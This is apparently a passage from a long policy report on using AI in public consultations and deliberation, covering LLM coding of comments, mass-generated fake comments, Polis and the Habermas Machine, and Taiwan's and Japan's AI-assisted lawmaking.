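But the models rarely agreed on themes. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each produced well over 200 themes on average, while Mistral Medium produced 137. Even after the researchers merged labels with similar meanings, all four models assigned the same theme to only 1.4% of the comments. For 78% of the comments, the models gave three or four different themes.

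In one comment, a convenience store worker objected to a rule requiring stores to display a set number of units of each product, because perishable food would spoil. Gemini labelled the comment "inventory waste", GPT-5.4 "small store burden", and the other two models "small business impact". All three labels are fair, but an official who reads about waste might relax the rule for perishable food in every shop, while one who reads about small businesses might exempt small shops from the whole rule. The choice of label is partly a choice about whose problem the government should solve, but it would not affect a score that measures how well a model tells supporters from opponents.

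The researchers then gave the models a list of 17 categories written by nutrition experts, and agreement among all four rose to 30%. Accuracy in choosing themes ranged from 41% for Mistral to 70% for Gemini, although Mistral had earlier scored best at telling supporters from opponents. A department that chose its model by that earlier score would have ended up with the least accurate one for themes. Even the theme scores only measure agreement with one reading of 150 comments.

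Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. They suggest running several models, keeping each one's label and sending people the comments on which the models differ. Even with the experts' list, people would have to read 883 of the 1,260 comments. If they read only those with three or more themes or a dispute over support, they would read 266, or 21%. At that rate, people would have to read about 10,500 responses in a consultation that received 50,000, which would take 56 hours at 19 seconds each.

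Reading the models' labels may also help people think. A human annotator who saw them changed 21 of 40 labels, and nine of the new labels included points missing from all the models' labels.

Comparing two models' answers is more useful when they disagree than when they agree. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) asked models and people to rate summaries of survey comments. Each model agreed with the human ratings 76% to 79% of the time, but two of the models agreed with each other 91% of the time. Those models are now old, but newer ones may also share mistakes, so a second model isn't an independent check.

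### A flaw that 100 people noticed

Suppose 100 of 50,000 responses point out a serious flaw in a bill, and a classifier catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 49,900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not | 2,495 | 47,405 | 49,900 |
| Total | 2,575 | 47,425 | 50,000 |

Only 80 of the 2,575 flagged responses, or roughly 3%, are about the flaw, yet the classifier labels 95% of all responses correctly. A classifier that never flagged anything would get 99.8% right, so overall accuracy is the wrong measure for rare themes.

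Officials should therefore read every response the classifier flags. At two minutes each, 2,575 responses take 86 hours, which is a small burden compared with passing a law that doesn't work. Checking only a small sample could easily mislead them. A sample of 50 flagged responses would contain only one or two real cases, so a hurried team might dismiss all the flagged responses as false alarms.

The 20 missed responses are much harder to find. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged responses has about a one in three chance of including any of them, and the team would have to read about 6,600 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. One clear explanation of a flaw is enough, so missing 20 people hardly matters if they make the same point as the other 80. But if only one person noticed the flaw, there is a one in five chance that nobody in government ever reads about it. The classifier could also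 fail to recognize the argument and miss all 100 responses.

A classifier can also only sort responses into the themes it is given. If neither the model nor the officials list the flaw as a theme, the software will file those 100 responses under another theme or none. Consult's evaluation is little help here, because its test of whether the tool ranked themes correctly left out any theme with less than 5% of the responses, and this one has 0.2%.

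Reviewers in that evaluation could mark a response "None of the above" if it made a real point that no theme covered, and they did so for 4.5% of responses. Consult didn't have that option. If it did, and used the label as often as the reviewers, it would mark 2,250 responses in a consultation of 50,000. Someone who knows the policy well should read all of these, since they are the most likely to contain a new objection.

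### Comments sent in bulk

Writing a letter to the government used to take some effort, which kept the number of letters down. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists public comments among the many things that AI can now produce with almost no effort.

In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda get fewer than ten, according to SEJ's *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. The agency's director received an email thanking him for his "opposition" to the rules, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment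 system have an AI problem?* (2026).

Agency staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written the comments, according to California Environmental Voters' *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General*. Three denials aren't enough to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were fake, and some senders may have knowingly let the platform write for them. But one member changing sides would have tied the vote. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate.

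A similar dispute arose in Ohio in August 2026 over seemingly fake comments against clean energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). This kind of fraud is older than LLMs. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) describes how firms working for US telecom companies flooded a regulator with comments in the names of fake and dead people. LLMs add variety, since they can word each of 20,000 comments differently.

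People can sometimes inflate a comment count without writing the extra comments. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the US government's comment website could enter the number of people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to its public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal, and its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another proposal that had about 164,000.

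### What the remedies cost

A government could require people to prove who they are. A light check, such as emailing a confirmation link to the address on each comment, might have exposed the California comments before the vote. Checking official identity documents would stop more fraud, but it would also deter people with good reason to stay anonymous. For example, one US proposal that drew a large number of comments in 2026 would exclude undocumented immigrants from the population count that determines each state's seats in the House. Few undocumented immigrants would show the government identity documents in order to object. Checking documents would also give the government a database of named people's political opinions. An identity check also doesn't show whether a real person used AI to write, though this is often harmless and helps people who find writing difficult.

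Removing duplicates requires no personal information. Ordinary software can find exact copies, but finding 20,000 reworded versions of one letter requires comparing their meanings. That comparison can also flag a genuine letter whose author added a paragraph about the sewage in a local river. Officials should group similar letters instead of deleting them, and read whatever the senders added. The Water Commission did something similar when it reported separately on 970 letters that followed one campaign's template.

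A government can also weigh arguments instead of counting them, so that 20,000 versions of one argument carry no more weight than a single good one. US law allows this. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that agencies have no legal duty to consider the number of comments, and that few comments in the largest sets contain substance that could improve a rule. But Consult's dashboard encourages counting because it shows how often each theme appears. When 96% of responses come from campaigns, those counts may mostly reflect the campaigns' questions and the size of their mailing lists.

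Weighing submissions doesn't reduce privacy, but it gives officials more discretion. They decide what counts as substance, and lawyers and trade associations know how to write in the style officials expect. Someone who simply describes life without a disability benefit may get less weight. Publishing the submissions would let outsiders check the officials' judgement and even rerun the analysis, since Consult's code is public. But the UK government has left it to the Water Commission to decide whether to publish the submissions it received, according to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission*. Officials would also have to remove medical details from answers about disability benefits before publishing them.

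If a legislature wants to know how many people support a proposal, it should ask a random sample of residents. If 1,000 people are sampled and all reply, the result is usually within about three percentage points of the truth. No campaign can flood the sample because nobody can volunteer for it, but this also excludes everyone who isn't selected. The organisers need a register of names or addresses, although they can discard it after sending the invitations. A survey is also a poor way to find a flaw in a bill. If one resident in 500 had noticed the flaw, a sample of 1,000 would include about two of them, and the survey might have no question that let them mention it.

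## Running fast public deliberation with AI

People who respond to a public consultation rarely hear from each other, and real deliberation among them can take a very long time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States spent 20 years rewriting its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, experts and advocates went through many rounds of feedback, and the resulting formula, which weighs ten variables, was widely praised.

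### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that three democratic goals are hard to achieve together: inclusion (as many people as possible take part), political equality (everyone's voice counts the same) and deliberation (people think the issue through). A referendum offers inclusion and equality, but voters needn't discuss the question. Anyone can join an open online forum, but organised groups can dominate it. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen residents study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. This provides equality and deliberation, but assemblies typically have only 50 to 200 members (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *Position*).

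Public deliberation is slow mainly because it takes time to listen to everyone in turn. AI tools for large deliberations save time by reducing how much each participant has to hear, so it matters how much real deliberation is left.

### How Polis maps opinions

Opinion mapping means grouping participants by how they vote on short statements, then finding statements that several groups support. The leading example is Polis, open-source software best known for its use in Taiwan. An organiser writes some opening statements, such as "Hosts should have to register with the city." Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to anyone else's.

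The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Many cells are empty because few people vote on everything. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement (Grossi 2026, *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*). It then uses a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to place the participants on a flat map where people who voted alike are close together. Finally, it divides the participants into two to five groups based on their positions on the map.

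Polis scores each statement by how well it does across all the groups. As The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains, the software first estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree:

(number agreeing + 1) / (number voting + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from counting too much. A group with no votes gets an estimate of 1/2, and a group with a single vote in favour gets 2/3 instead of 1. The software then multiplies the groups' estimates together.

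Suppose a city asks residents about short-term rentals, and Polis finds a group of 98 people and another of 48. Everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agree in group of 98 | Agree in group of 48 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts should have to register | 60 | 30 | 62% | 0.61 × 0.62 = 0.38 |
| The city should ban short-term rentals | 97 | 4 | 69% | 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.10 |

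The ban has more support overall, but its score is only about a quarter as high because nearly everyone in the smaller group opposes it. This is deliberate, because the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, wants even one small, united group to be able to keep a statement from scoring well, so that a majority can't simply get its way.

Multiplying approval rates can also produce odd results. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups, of 70 and 30 people, in which 60 people in total support a statement. If 42 of the 70 and 18 of the 30 support it, both groups are 60% in favour and the product is 0.36, leaving out the added 1 and 2. If 30 of the 70 and all of the 30 support it, the product rises to 0.43, even though most of the larger group opposes the statement. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest approval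 rate in any group instead, so it would score the even split higher.

Blair and colleagues' main objection to Polis is that it relies on a single division into groups. Two residents who vote alike on rentals may disagree sharply about parking. To score a statement, Blair and colleagues instead take each of the other statements in turn, split the participants into those who agree with it and those who don't, measure how well the statement being scored does on both sides, and average the results. In their tests, these scores were much more robust to missing votes than Polis's.

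### Is voting on statements deliberation?

Participants in Polis conversations usually vote on only some of the statements. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 of these conversations, with nearly 6.9 million votes in total. The median conversation had 332 participants and ran for 11 days. In conversations that stayed open to new statements, the typical participant voted on only 15% of the statements available, so the software had to fill in most of that person's votes.

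The median participant spent about four minutes voting on Polis, and only 8.5% of participants came back for a second session. The true share may be higher, because Polis recognises people by a browser cookie and may count someone who returns as a new participant. Four minutes is enough to vote on about 30 statements but not to weigh the reasons for them, and participants can't ask their opponents for reasons. Polis is therefore better at finding out what a large group thinks than at helping its members deliberate.

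Polis conversations can save a deliberative body time by showing it which proposals divide people and which don't. In 2022 Austria ran five of them, with more than 5,000 participants, to inform a national climate assembly that met over six weekends. A parliamentary committee could do the same in the weeks before its hearings.

A committee that ran a deliberation on Polis would have a lot of influence over the result. Organisers in Gelauff's data wrote a median of 23 opening statements and rejected about 45% of the roughly 37,000 statements that participants submitted. Polis doesn't tell participants what happened to their statements. Many of the rejected statements were presumably duplicates or abuse, but an organiser could also remove an awkward proposal before anyone had voted on it. A committee should publish the statements it rejects, with its reasons.

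### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas, to draft and revise joint statements for a group. It works with written opinions, so it can take account of people's reasons as well as their votes.

Suppose five residents discuss whether their city should license short-term rentals. Each writes a short paragraph giving a position and reasons. A language model drafts many candidate statements from these paragraphs, perhaps 32. Another model predicts how each resident would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote. The system uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election and shows the winning statement to the group. The residents write criticisms of it, and the system drafts new candidates in response and holds another election.

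The election uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. If one candidate beats each of the others, it wins. (The method has a further rule for cases where none does.) Here are some imaginary predictions for three candidates:

| Residents | Predicted first choice | Predicted second choice | Predicted third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | License every rental | License only frequent rentals | No licences |
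| Two | No licences | License only frequent rentals | License every rental |
| One | License only frequent rentals | License every rental | No licences |

Licensing only frequent rentals has the fewest first choices, but it beats each other option three votes to two. The method can therefore find a compromise that counting only first choices would miss.

The result also depends heavily on the predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that the fifth resident would most prefer licensing every rental, that option beats each of the others three to two, and the group receives one side's demand instead of a compromise. In DeepMind's trials, participants ranked some candidates themselves before criticising the winner, which gave them a chance to correct such mistakes.

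### What the 2024 trials found

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024) reported trials with 5,734 participants. People in the UK formed groups of up to five and discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes, including time for criticism and revision.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by people playing the role of mediator, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a modest margin, with more than 56% preferring the machine's statements. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the original ones, which suggests that the round of criticism was worth the time.

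The machine produced its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. This saves little time in a group of five, because the members still have to write and read. The speed would matter much more in a group of 500, where a human mediator couldn't do the job at all.

In the trials, groups were also less divided after using the machine, but not after simply sharing opinions with each other. This is the best evidence that the process involves some real deliberation. But the trials measured people's views right after the discussion, so they can't show whether anyone still held their new view a month later.

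*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) reports that support tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones. The first drafts of the statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised drafts gave the minority more than its share. A statement can therefore give dissenters plenty of space while the dissenters move towards the majority. It is hard to know whether they found the majority's arguments convincing or just went along with the majority, but participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

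Some critics object to the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes an argument by the scholar Volpe that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, since Habermas never held that discussion should be steered towards agreement. This worry is reasonable if the system produces a vague statement that everyone can sign. But as Tessler and colleagues point out, designers could just as easily instruct the system to state what the group agrees on and where it differs. A committee about to vote might find that more useful than a consensus.

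### From five people to 1,000

Tessler and colleagues, who include several of the machine's creators, argue that its real promise is scale. The amount of text that leading language models can read at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, so a model could take in thousands of opinions. But nobody could easily check whether the resulting statement reflected those opinions faithfully, and a statement designed to please 1,000 people might be short and bland.

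They therefore suggest building the statement in stages, much like a hierarchical summary of a debate. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of the common ground at each table. It would then combine these statements in ten clusters of ten, and finally combine the ten results into one. If every stage took 15 minutes, the process would take 45, and participants could compare their own table's statement with the combined ones.

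This proposal still needs testing. One danger is that each stage can lose a minority's views. Suppose, as a worst case, that each statement follows the majority. Six people can then control a table of ten, six tables can control a cluster of ten, and six of the ten clusters can control the result. A position with 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 supporters could win among 1,000 people if its supporters sat at the right tables. Random seating would make this extremely unlikely, but it would also spread a minority of 100 to about one person per table, and its views could be left out of every table's statement.

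The organisers would also have to decide who criticises the statements at the upper stages. If all 1,000 people do, the machine has to handle 1,000 criticisms at once, which is what the tables were meant to avoid. If each table sends one person, the other 900 have no further say.

Tessler and colleagues consider the fairness of each part of the system separately. The drafts need to cover the range of views in the group, the predicted rankings need to be equally accurate for everyone, and the voting rule needs to count everyone fairly. The voting rule is the easiest part to check because it is public. The predictions seem the most likely to fail, since language models can be worse at judging the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or other languages. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, which would be a sensible minimum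 for any public use.

### Agents that argue for a user

People still have to write opinions and criticisms for the Habermas Machine, which limits how many questions they can discuss. Habermolt, an experimental public website, removes most of this work by giving each user an AI agent that takes part on their behalf. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports in *Supercooperation* that the petition website Change.org has since hired the Habermolt team. A member of the foundation's staff co-wrote the Habermolt paper.

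In the system described in *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), an agent interviews its user and saves what it learns in a text file. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open debates and joins those it judges it has enough information about. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the candidate statements and can add one of its own. The Schulze method combines the agents' rankings to select a winning statement, which can change whenever a new agent joins or a user edits an opinion. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

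By May 2026, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 debates. Agents could also interview their users about the topic before writing, and Low and colleagues compared opinions written with and without one of these interviews. They measured how similar opinions in the same debate were, on a scale where 1 means the closest match. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents working alone began with the same four words.

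Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and users who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. But agents with more information about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions. It seems likely that the agents were partly giving the language model's usual answer to the question rather than the user's. If so, a debate among 10,000 agents could contain far fewer than 10,000 views.

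Only 8 of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted opinions had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions or may never have looked at them. Correcting an agent's memory affects its future opinions but not the ones it has already submitted in other debates.

The winning statements also tend to be vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement in ten debates and had two AI models judge the results. On a five-point scale of how ready a statement was to become policy, statements from Habermolt's method scored 2.2 with one judge and 1.5 with the other. Statements from a single prompt asking a language model to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that specific statements represent people less well, but the two judges gave very different results on this point. One chose the specific statement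 over a standard summary in 26% of comparisons, the other in 87%. No human users judged the statements, so it isn't clear how large the trade-off is.

If a legislature relied on agents like these, it would come close to bypassing the public. The users would have consented in a general way, but many wouldn't know what their agents had said or which debates the agents had joined, and they wouldn't have heard anyone else's reasons. Low and colleagues leave open whether a user might change their mind after reading the result. An agent that interviews its user about a specific bill and gets the user's approval for every submission would be slower, but the user would at least have thought about the bill.

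### The dispute over opaque models

Researchers disagree about whether language models should have a central role in public deliberation. Enríquez and colleagues think AI should help deliberation reach far more people. Human facilitators are expensive, whereas software can translate, summarise and moderate for an extra participant at very little cost. They cite an experiment in which a language model suggested politer or clearer wording to people arguing about politics. The conversations improved, but people's views on policy didn't shift. This kind of help keeps people talking to each other, which *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, also recommends as a role for AI.

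But Enríquez and colleagues want AI to find agreement in what people have said, as Polis does, and worry that a system that generates agreement may replace the discussion. They say AI should make information easier to get, but that the work of understanding other views can't be shortened without losing the benefits. They accept that the evidence comes from carefully designed settings and doesn't show that the tools work reliably elsewhere.

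The distinction between discovering and generating agreement is useful, but applying it strictly would rule out too much, because compromises often require wording that nobody proposed at the start. Two committee members who settle on licensing only frequent rentals, for example, have also generated a new position. It matters more that the people involved can reject the machine's wording and have time to do so.

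Grossi argues that people in a democracy should be able to retrace how a process reached its result. In practice, nobody can do this for a statement written by a language model with perhaps trillions of internal numbers, so nobody can properly justify the statement to a participant who dislikes it. Grossi would still use such models for tasks like translation, but he thinks a simpler algorithm may be the better choice for the core of a high-stakes process, even if its results are somewhat worse.

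*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI summary of 15,000 comments on healthcare that files Spanish speakers' concern about undocumented residents under "access and affordability". Neither the participants nor the organisers could easily notice the error. Weinberg recommends showing people how the system classified their comments and letting them object.

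Polis's results are also hard to retrace, even though it takes a simpler approach, with public code and a score that fits on one line. Polis updates its groups as votes come in, starting each time from the previous grouping, and it doesn't export the intermediate steps. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. The recalculated groups aren't necessarily better, but a different grouping can change which statements appear to have broad support.

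Polis also had a bug in how it chose which statements to show people. It is supposed to favour new statements and those that people tend to agree with, among others. If two statements are otherwise equal, one with ten votes in favour should get 121 times the weight of one with ten votes against. From March 2025 to July 2026, the bug gave every statement the same weight. Gelauff could confirm this because the code is public, but the bug had already affected conversations for over a year.

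Grossi also criticizes Polis because filling the gaps in the table gives people opinions they never expressed, and because the method that draws the map wasn't designed for yes-or-no votes. So a simple algorithm isn't necessarily fair or transparent. But critics can identify these faults precisely and programmers can fix them, which is much harder with a language model.

The two approaches could also work together. A language model could draft the statements, and people could vote on them under a simple, published rule. The model's reasoning would remain opaque, but anyone could recount the votes. Participants would still need a way to add a statement if the model had left out their view, because even a fair vote wouldn't correct that omission.

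### When the result affects a real decision

The participants in the 2024 trials had little reason to lie or to refuse a compromise, since no law depended on what they said. Most came from an online platform that recruits people for studies. A smaller test with a representative UK sample gave similar results, but it doesn't show how people would behave in a real political dispute. Tessler and colleagues say that the machine treats people's stated views as sincere, and that some people might learn to manipulate it with practice. They also don't know whether people would take part in good faith, or whether they would keep trusting the system during a political fight.

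At a workshop on AI and democracy in Seoul in July 2026, 57 participants used Polis to vote on 33 statements. The statement with the widest agreement was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail once they face real political incentives. The poll covered only one workshop, but many of those present build or study such tools.

In the rentals example, registration scored 0.38 among the original 146 residents. Suppose an association of hosts then sends 48 members to vote against it, and Polis puts them in a group of their own. That group's estimate is (0 + 1) / (48 + 2) = 0.02, so the score for registration falls below 0.01. The hosts may be sincere, and the city should hear from them. But one person could also pose as several by clearing their cookies and coming back as a new participant. Gelauff set aside two conversations because of doubts about the integrity of their votes.

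A city could require a login, which would make it harder to vote twice but wouldn't stop the association from recruiting its members. Inviting only a random sample of residents would prevent the recruiting too, but the city would give up the wide participation that Polis was supposed to provide.

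## Turning public conclusions into law

A public deliberation can reach a conclusion in an afternoon, but the conclusion becomes law only if a minister or lawmaker puts it in a bill and a majority votes for the bill. Audrey Tang, who was then Taiwan's digital minister, often describes a case from March 2024 in which this happened quickly. About 450 citizens met online and agreed on a package of measures against deepfake advertisements, which use AI to imitate real people, such as a celebrity who seems to recommend an investment. According to Tang, a language model put the package together the same day, and the legislature had passed it by July. Public records confirm that the law passed quickly, but they also show that the government was working on much of it before the citizens met.

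### Taiwan's one-day assembly

Taiwan's digital ministry commissioned the assembly from a local university team, which ran it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The organisers used 111, the government's official number, to text 200,000 random phone numbers and got 1,760 valid responses, according to Liu's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024). They then chose a group that matched the population by age, sex and region, and 447 of its members took part on 23 March.

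According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, fewer than 1% of the people invited responded. Those who came were not typical, since about 88% had a college degree and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for about 54%. They weighted the survey results by age, sex and region, which does not correct for education.

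Participants read briefing material that experts had reviewed, then met in 44 online groups of about ten (Tang says there were 45). Twelve groups consisted of people who work in digital industries. Software ran each meeting, giving people turns, limiting their speaking time, encouraging quiet participants to speak and producing a live transcript. In remarks archived by SayIt, Tang compares the software to "a glorified chess clock". Each group also picked two questions for a panel of experts.

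According to Tang, a report on so many discussions usually takes days, but a language model combined 45 ideas from the rooms into one package by the end of the afternoon, and more than 85% of participants voted for it. The ministry's detailed results include no vote on a package. They come from a questionnaire about separate proposals, which 436 participants filled in before and after the discussion:

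| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Large fines for platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Suspending AI systems that break the standards until their makers fix them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms using new technology to detect AI-generated content | About 86% | About 89% |
| Platforms disclosing the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

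Tang's 85% may refer to a quick show of support that the ministry did not publish, or loosely summarise figures like these. Either way, nearly 90% of participants already favoured heavy fines before they discussed anything, so lawmakers could have learned much the same from an ordinary survey.

The discussion made far more difference to the proposal on algorithms, which lost a third of its support. The ministry doesn't explain why, but perhaps participants realised that scammers would read the disclosures too. A survey without discussion would have shown the legislature strong public support for the idea.

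The ministry also asked whether platforms should regulate themselves more or the government should supervise them more. Afterwards, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so at least 71.5% agreed with both. Lawmakers could have used this result to defend almost any division of responsibility between the two.

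### From assembly to statute

| Date | Step | Days since the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2024 | Citizens meet, and the organisers have a report the same day | 0 |
| 17 April 2024 | The ministry discusses the results with technology companies | 25 |
| 9 May 2024 | The cabinet approves an anti-fraud bill | 47 |
| 12 July 2024 | The legislature passes it | 111 |
| 30 November 2024 | Detailed rules for advertising platforms take effect | 252 |
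| 1 January 2025 | Platforms have to verify and disclose who is behind an advertisement | 284 |

The law came almost four months after the assembly, not two as Tang says in one talk, although the bill spent only 64 days in the legislature. Four months is still fast for a law that covers banks, phone companies and some of the world's largest platforms.

AI can't have contributed much to that speed. If the report had taken a week, the bill would presumably have passed after 118 days instead of 111. The software that ran the rooms probably mattered more, because the organisers didn't need to find 44 trained moderators for the same afternoon.

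The 17 April meeting with companies shows why the government wanted a statute. The transcript in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly* records Tang asking Google when it would start to penalise YouTube creators who hid their use of AI. Google's representative had no date. Meta's representative believed Meta had no tool yet for users to disclose AI content in ordinary posts. Both companies supported labelling in principle, but neither had to meet a deadline.

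The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act imposes deadlines and penalties. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024) announced that it applies to Google, YouTube, LINE, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, sets out the platforms' main duties. They must verify the identities of advertisers and whoever pays for the advertisements, normally disclose both, and ensure that any deepfake of a person is labelled. If the authorities notify a platform of a suspected scam, it has 24 hours to take the advertisement down. If it fails to do so, it may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser.

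Fines range from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about $345,000). In serious cases the government can restrict a platform's traffic or block access to it. The ministry issued its first fine in May 2025, charging Meta NT$1 million for not disclosing who was behind two Facebook advertisements.

Tang credits the citizens with the ideas of making platforms liable for victims' losses and slowing the platforms' traffic. Neither idea appears in the published questionnaire results, but the small groups may have raised them, since the organisers condensed the groups' discussions into ten broad concerns. One of these concerns was how to enforce penalties against foreign companies, and the act requires foreign platforms without an office in Taiwan to appoint a legal representative there.

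### A bill already on its way

Parts of the package predated the assembly. From autumn 2023, platforms had to remove fraudulent investment advertisements within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 each time (Taipei Times, 2023). Tang also counts an electronic signatures law, amended in May 2024, among the assembly's results, but Tang was urging the legislature to pass those amendments quickly two weeks before the citizens met (Taipei Times, 2024).

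The government was under pressure over fraud in any case. Taiwan had more than 20,000 telephone and online fraud cases in 2023, a record, according to *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, a report by the Control Yuan, the national watchdog. At the April meeting, Tang told the companies that an anti-fraud act was coming and would include some of the measures under discussion.

Most of the act deals with matters outside the assembly's four questions. The cabinet's draft set prison terms of three to ten years for frauds of NT$10 million or more, as Chin reports in *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*. The act as passed also requires banks to check customers more thoroughly and phone companies to verify subscribers' identities, according to Tseng and Yang's *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*.

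In December 2025, lawmakers cut the threshold for the heavier sentences to NT$1 million, after it had already fallen to NT$5 million (Taipei Times, 2025). This is some evidence that the process sped up lawmaking without bypassing the legislature, since elected members were still changing the terms.

So the assembly didn't start this law, but it may have helped it pass. No party held a majority at the time, as Tang points out, and rival parties can more easily accept a result from randomly invited citizens than a minister's own plan. The assembly may also have influenced details such as the deepfake label. The ministry claims only that the draft was in line with what the public had asked for.

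The effect on fraud is also less clear than Tang suggests. Tang, citing official sources, says deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% during 2025 and calls the problem almost solved. But according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, TikTok alone removed 45,063 scam advertisements between October 2025 and March 2026 after reports from the authorities. That figure covers every kind of scam, so deepfakes may well have become rare while other scam advertisements remained common.

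### From complaint to bill in Japan

Team Mirai, a Japanese party, lets citizens choose the subject, whereas in Taiwan a ministry chose it. The engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno founded the party in 2025, and it won one seat in the upper house that July and eleven in the lower house in February 2026, with almost 7% of the vote. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, a citizen describes a problem to the party's chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and drafts a policy proposal. If enough people back the idea, it becomes an official party proposal, which the party's lawmakers may submit to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

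The party receives the AI's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. Suppose a parent complains that a school won't let a dyslexic child use a tablet, but the summary says the school has no tablets. The first problem requires a rule change, and the second requires money. The parent would notice the mistake at once, while a party worker who read only the summary could not. But each citizen confirms only their own summary, so if the party merges 500 approved summaries into one proposal, none of the 500 people has approved the proposal.

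By 7 December 2025 the party's interview app had recorded more than 8,200 interviews, totalling about 5,000 hours, according to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026). They averaged about 37 minutes each, compared with the four minutes a typical Polis participant spends voting on statements. The party chooses the app's topics, about fifteen so far, and shares links on social media, so it hears from its followers rather than a random sample.

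The party has only 12 lawmakers in the Diet, so however careful its interviews are, it needs votes from other parties to pass anything. Many of its bills are small and uncontroversial. One would extend vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, to men. A group of lawmakers from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had already asked the health minister for routine male vaccination in December 2025, according to Pharma Japan's *LDP League Formally Urges Male HPV Shots Under NIP from FY2026* (2025). If the bill becomes law, it will be hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed.

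The party also wants to modernise the Diet. In July 2026 a group led by Anno and a former LDP digital minister called for online documents, AI tools for the staff of both houses, and remote attendance for members who are ill or giving birth (Adnkronos, *Japanese Lawmakers Propose AI Use for Diet Reform*, 2026). Seven parties backed the plan. Ninety-seven days after they submitted it, news came that the LDP had drafted a proposal to allow tablets in the chamber, which Anno celebrated on social media (J-CAST ニュース, *安野貴博氏、自民の本会議場タブレット案に「うおおおおお」*, 2026). Taiwan took only two weeks longer than that to go from the start of its process to passing its whole fraud act.

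### When the party has to take sides

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Team Mirai takes no position of its own on divisive issues. It puts them to a direct vote and acts only if there is consensus. This is a sensible rule for a party that wants to speak for people who disagree, but it also keeps existing law in place even when, for example, 70% want a change and 30% strongly oppose it.

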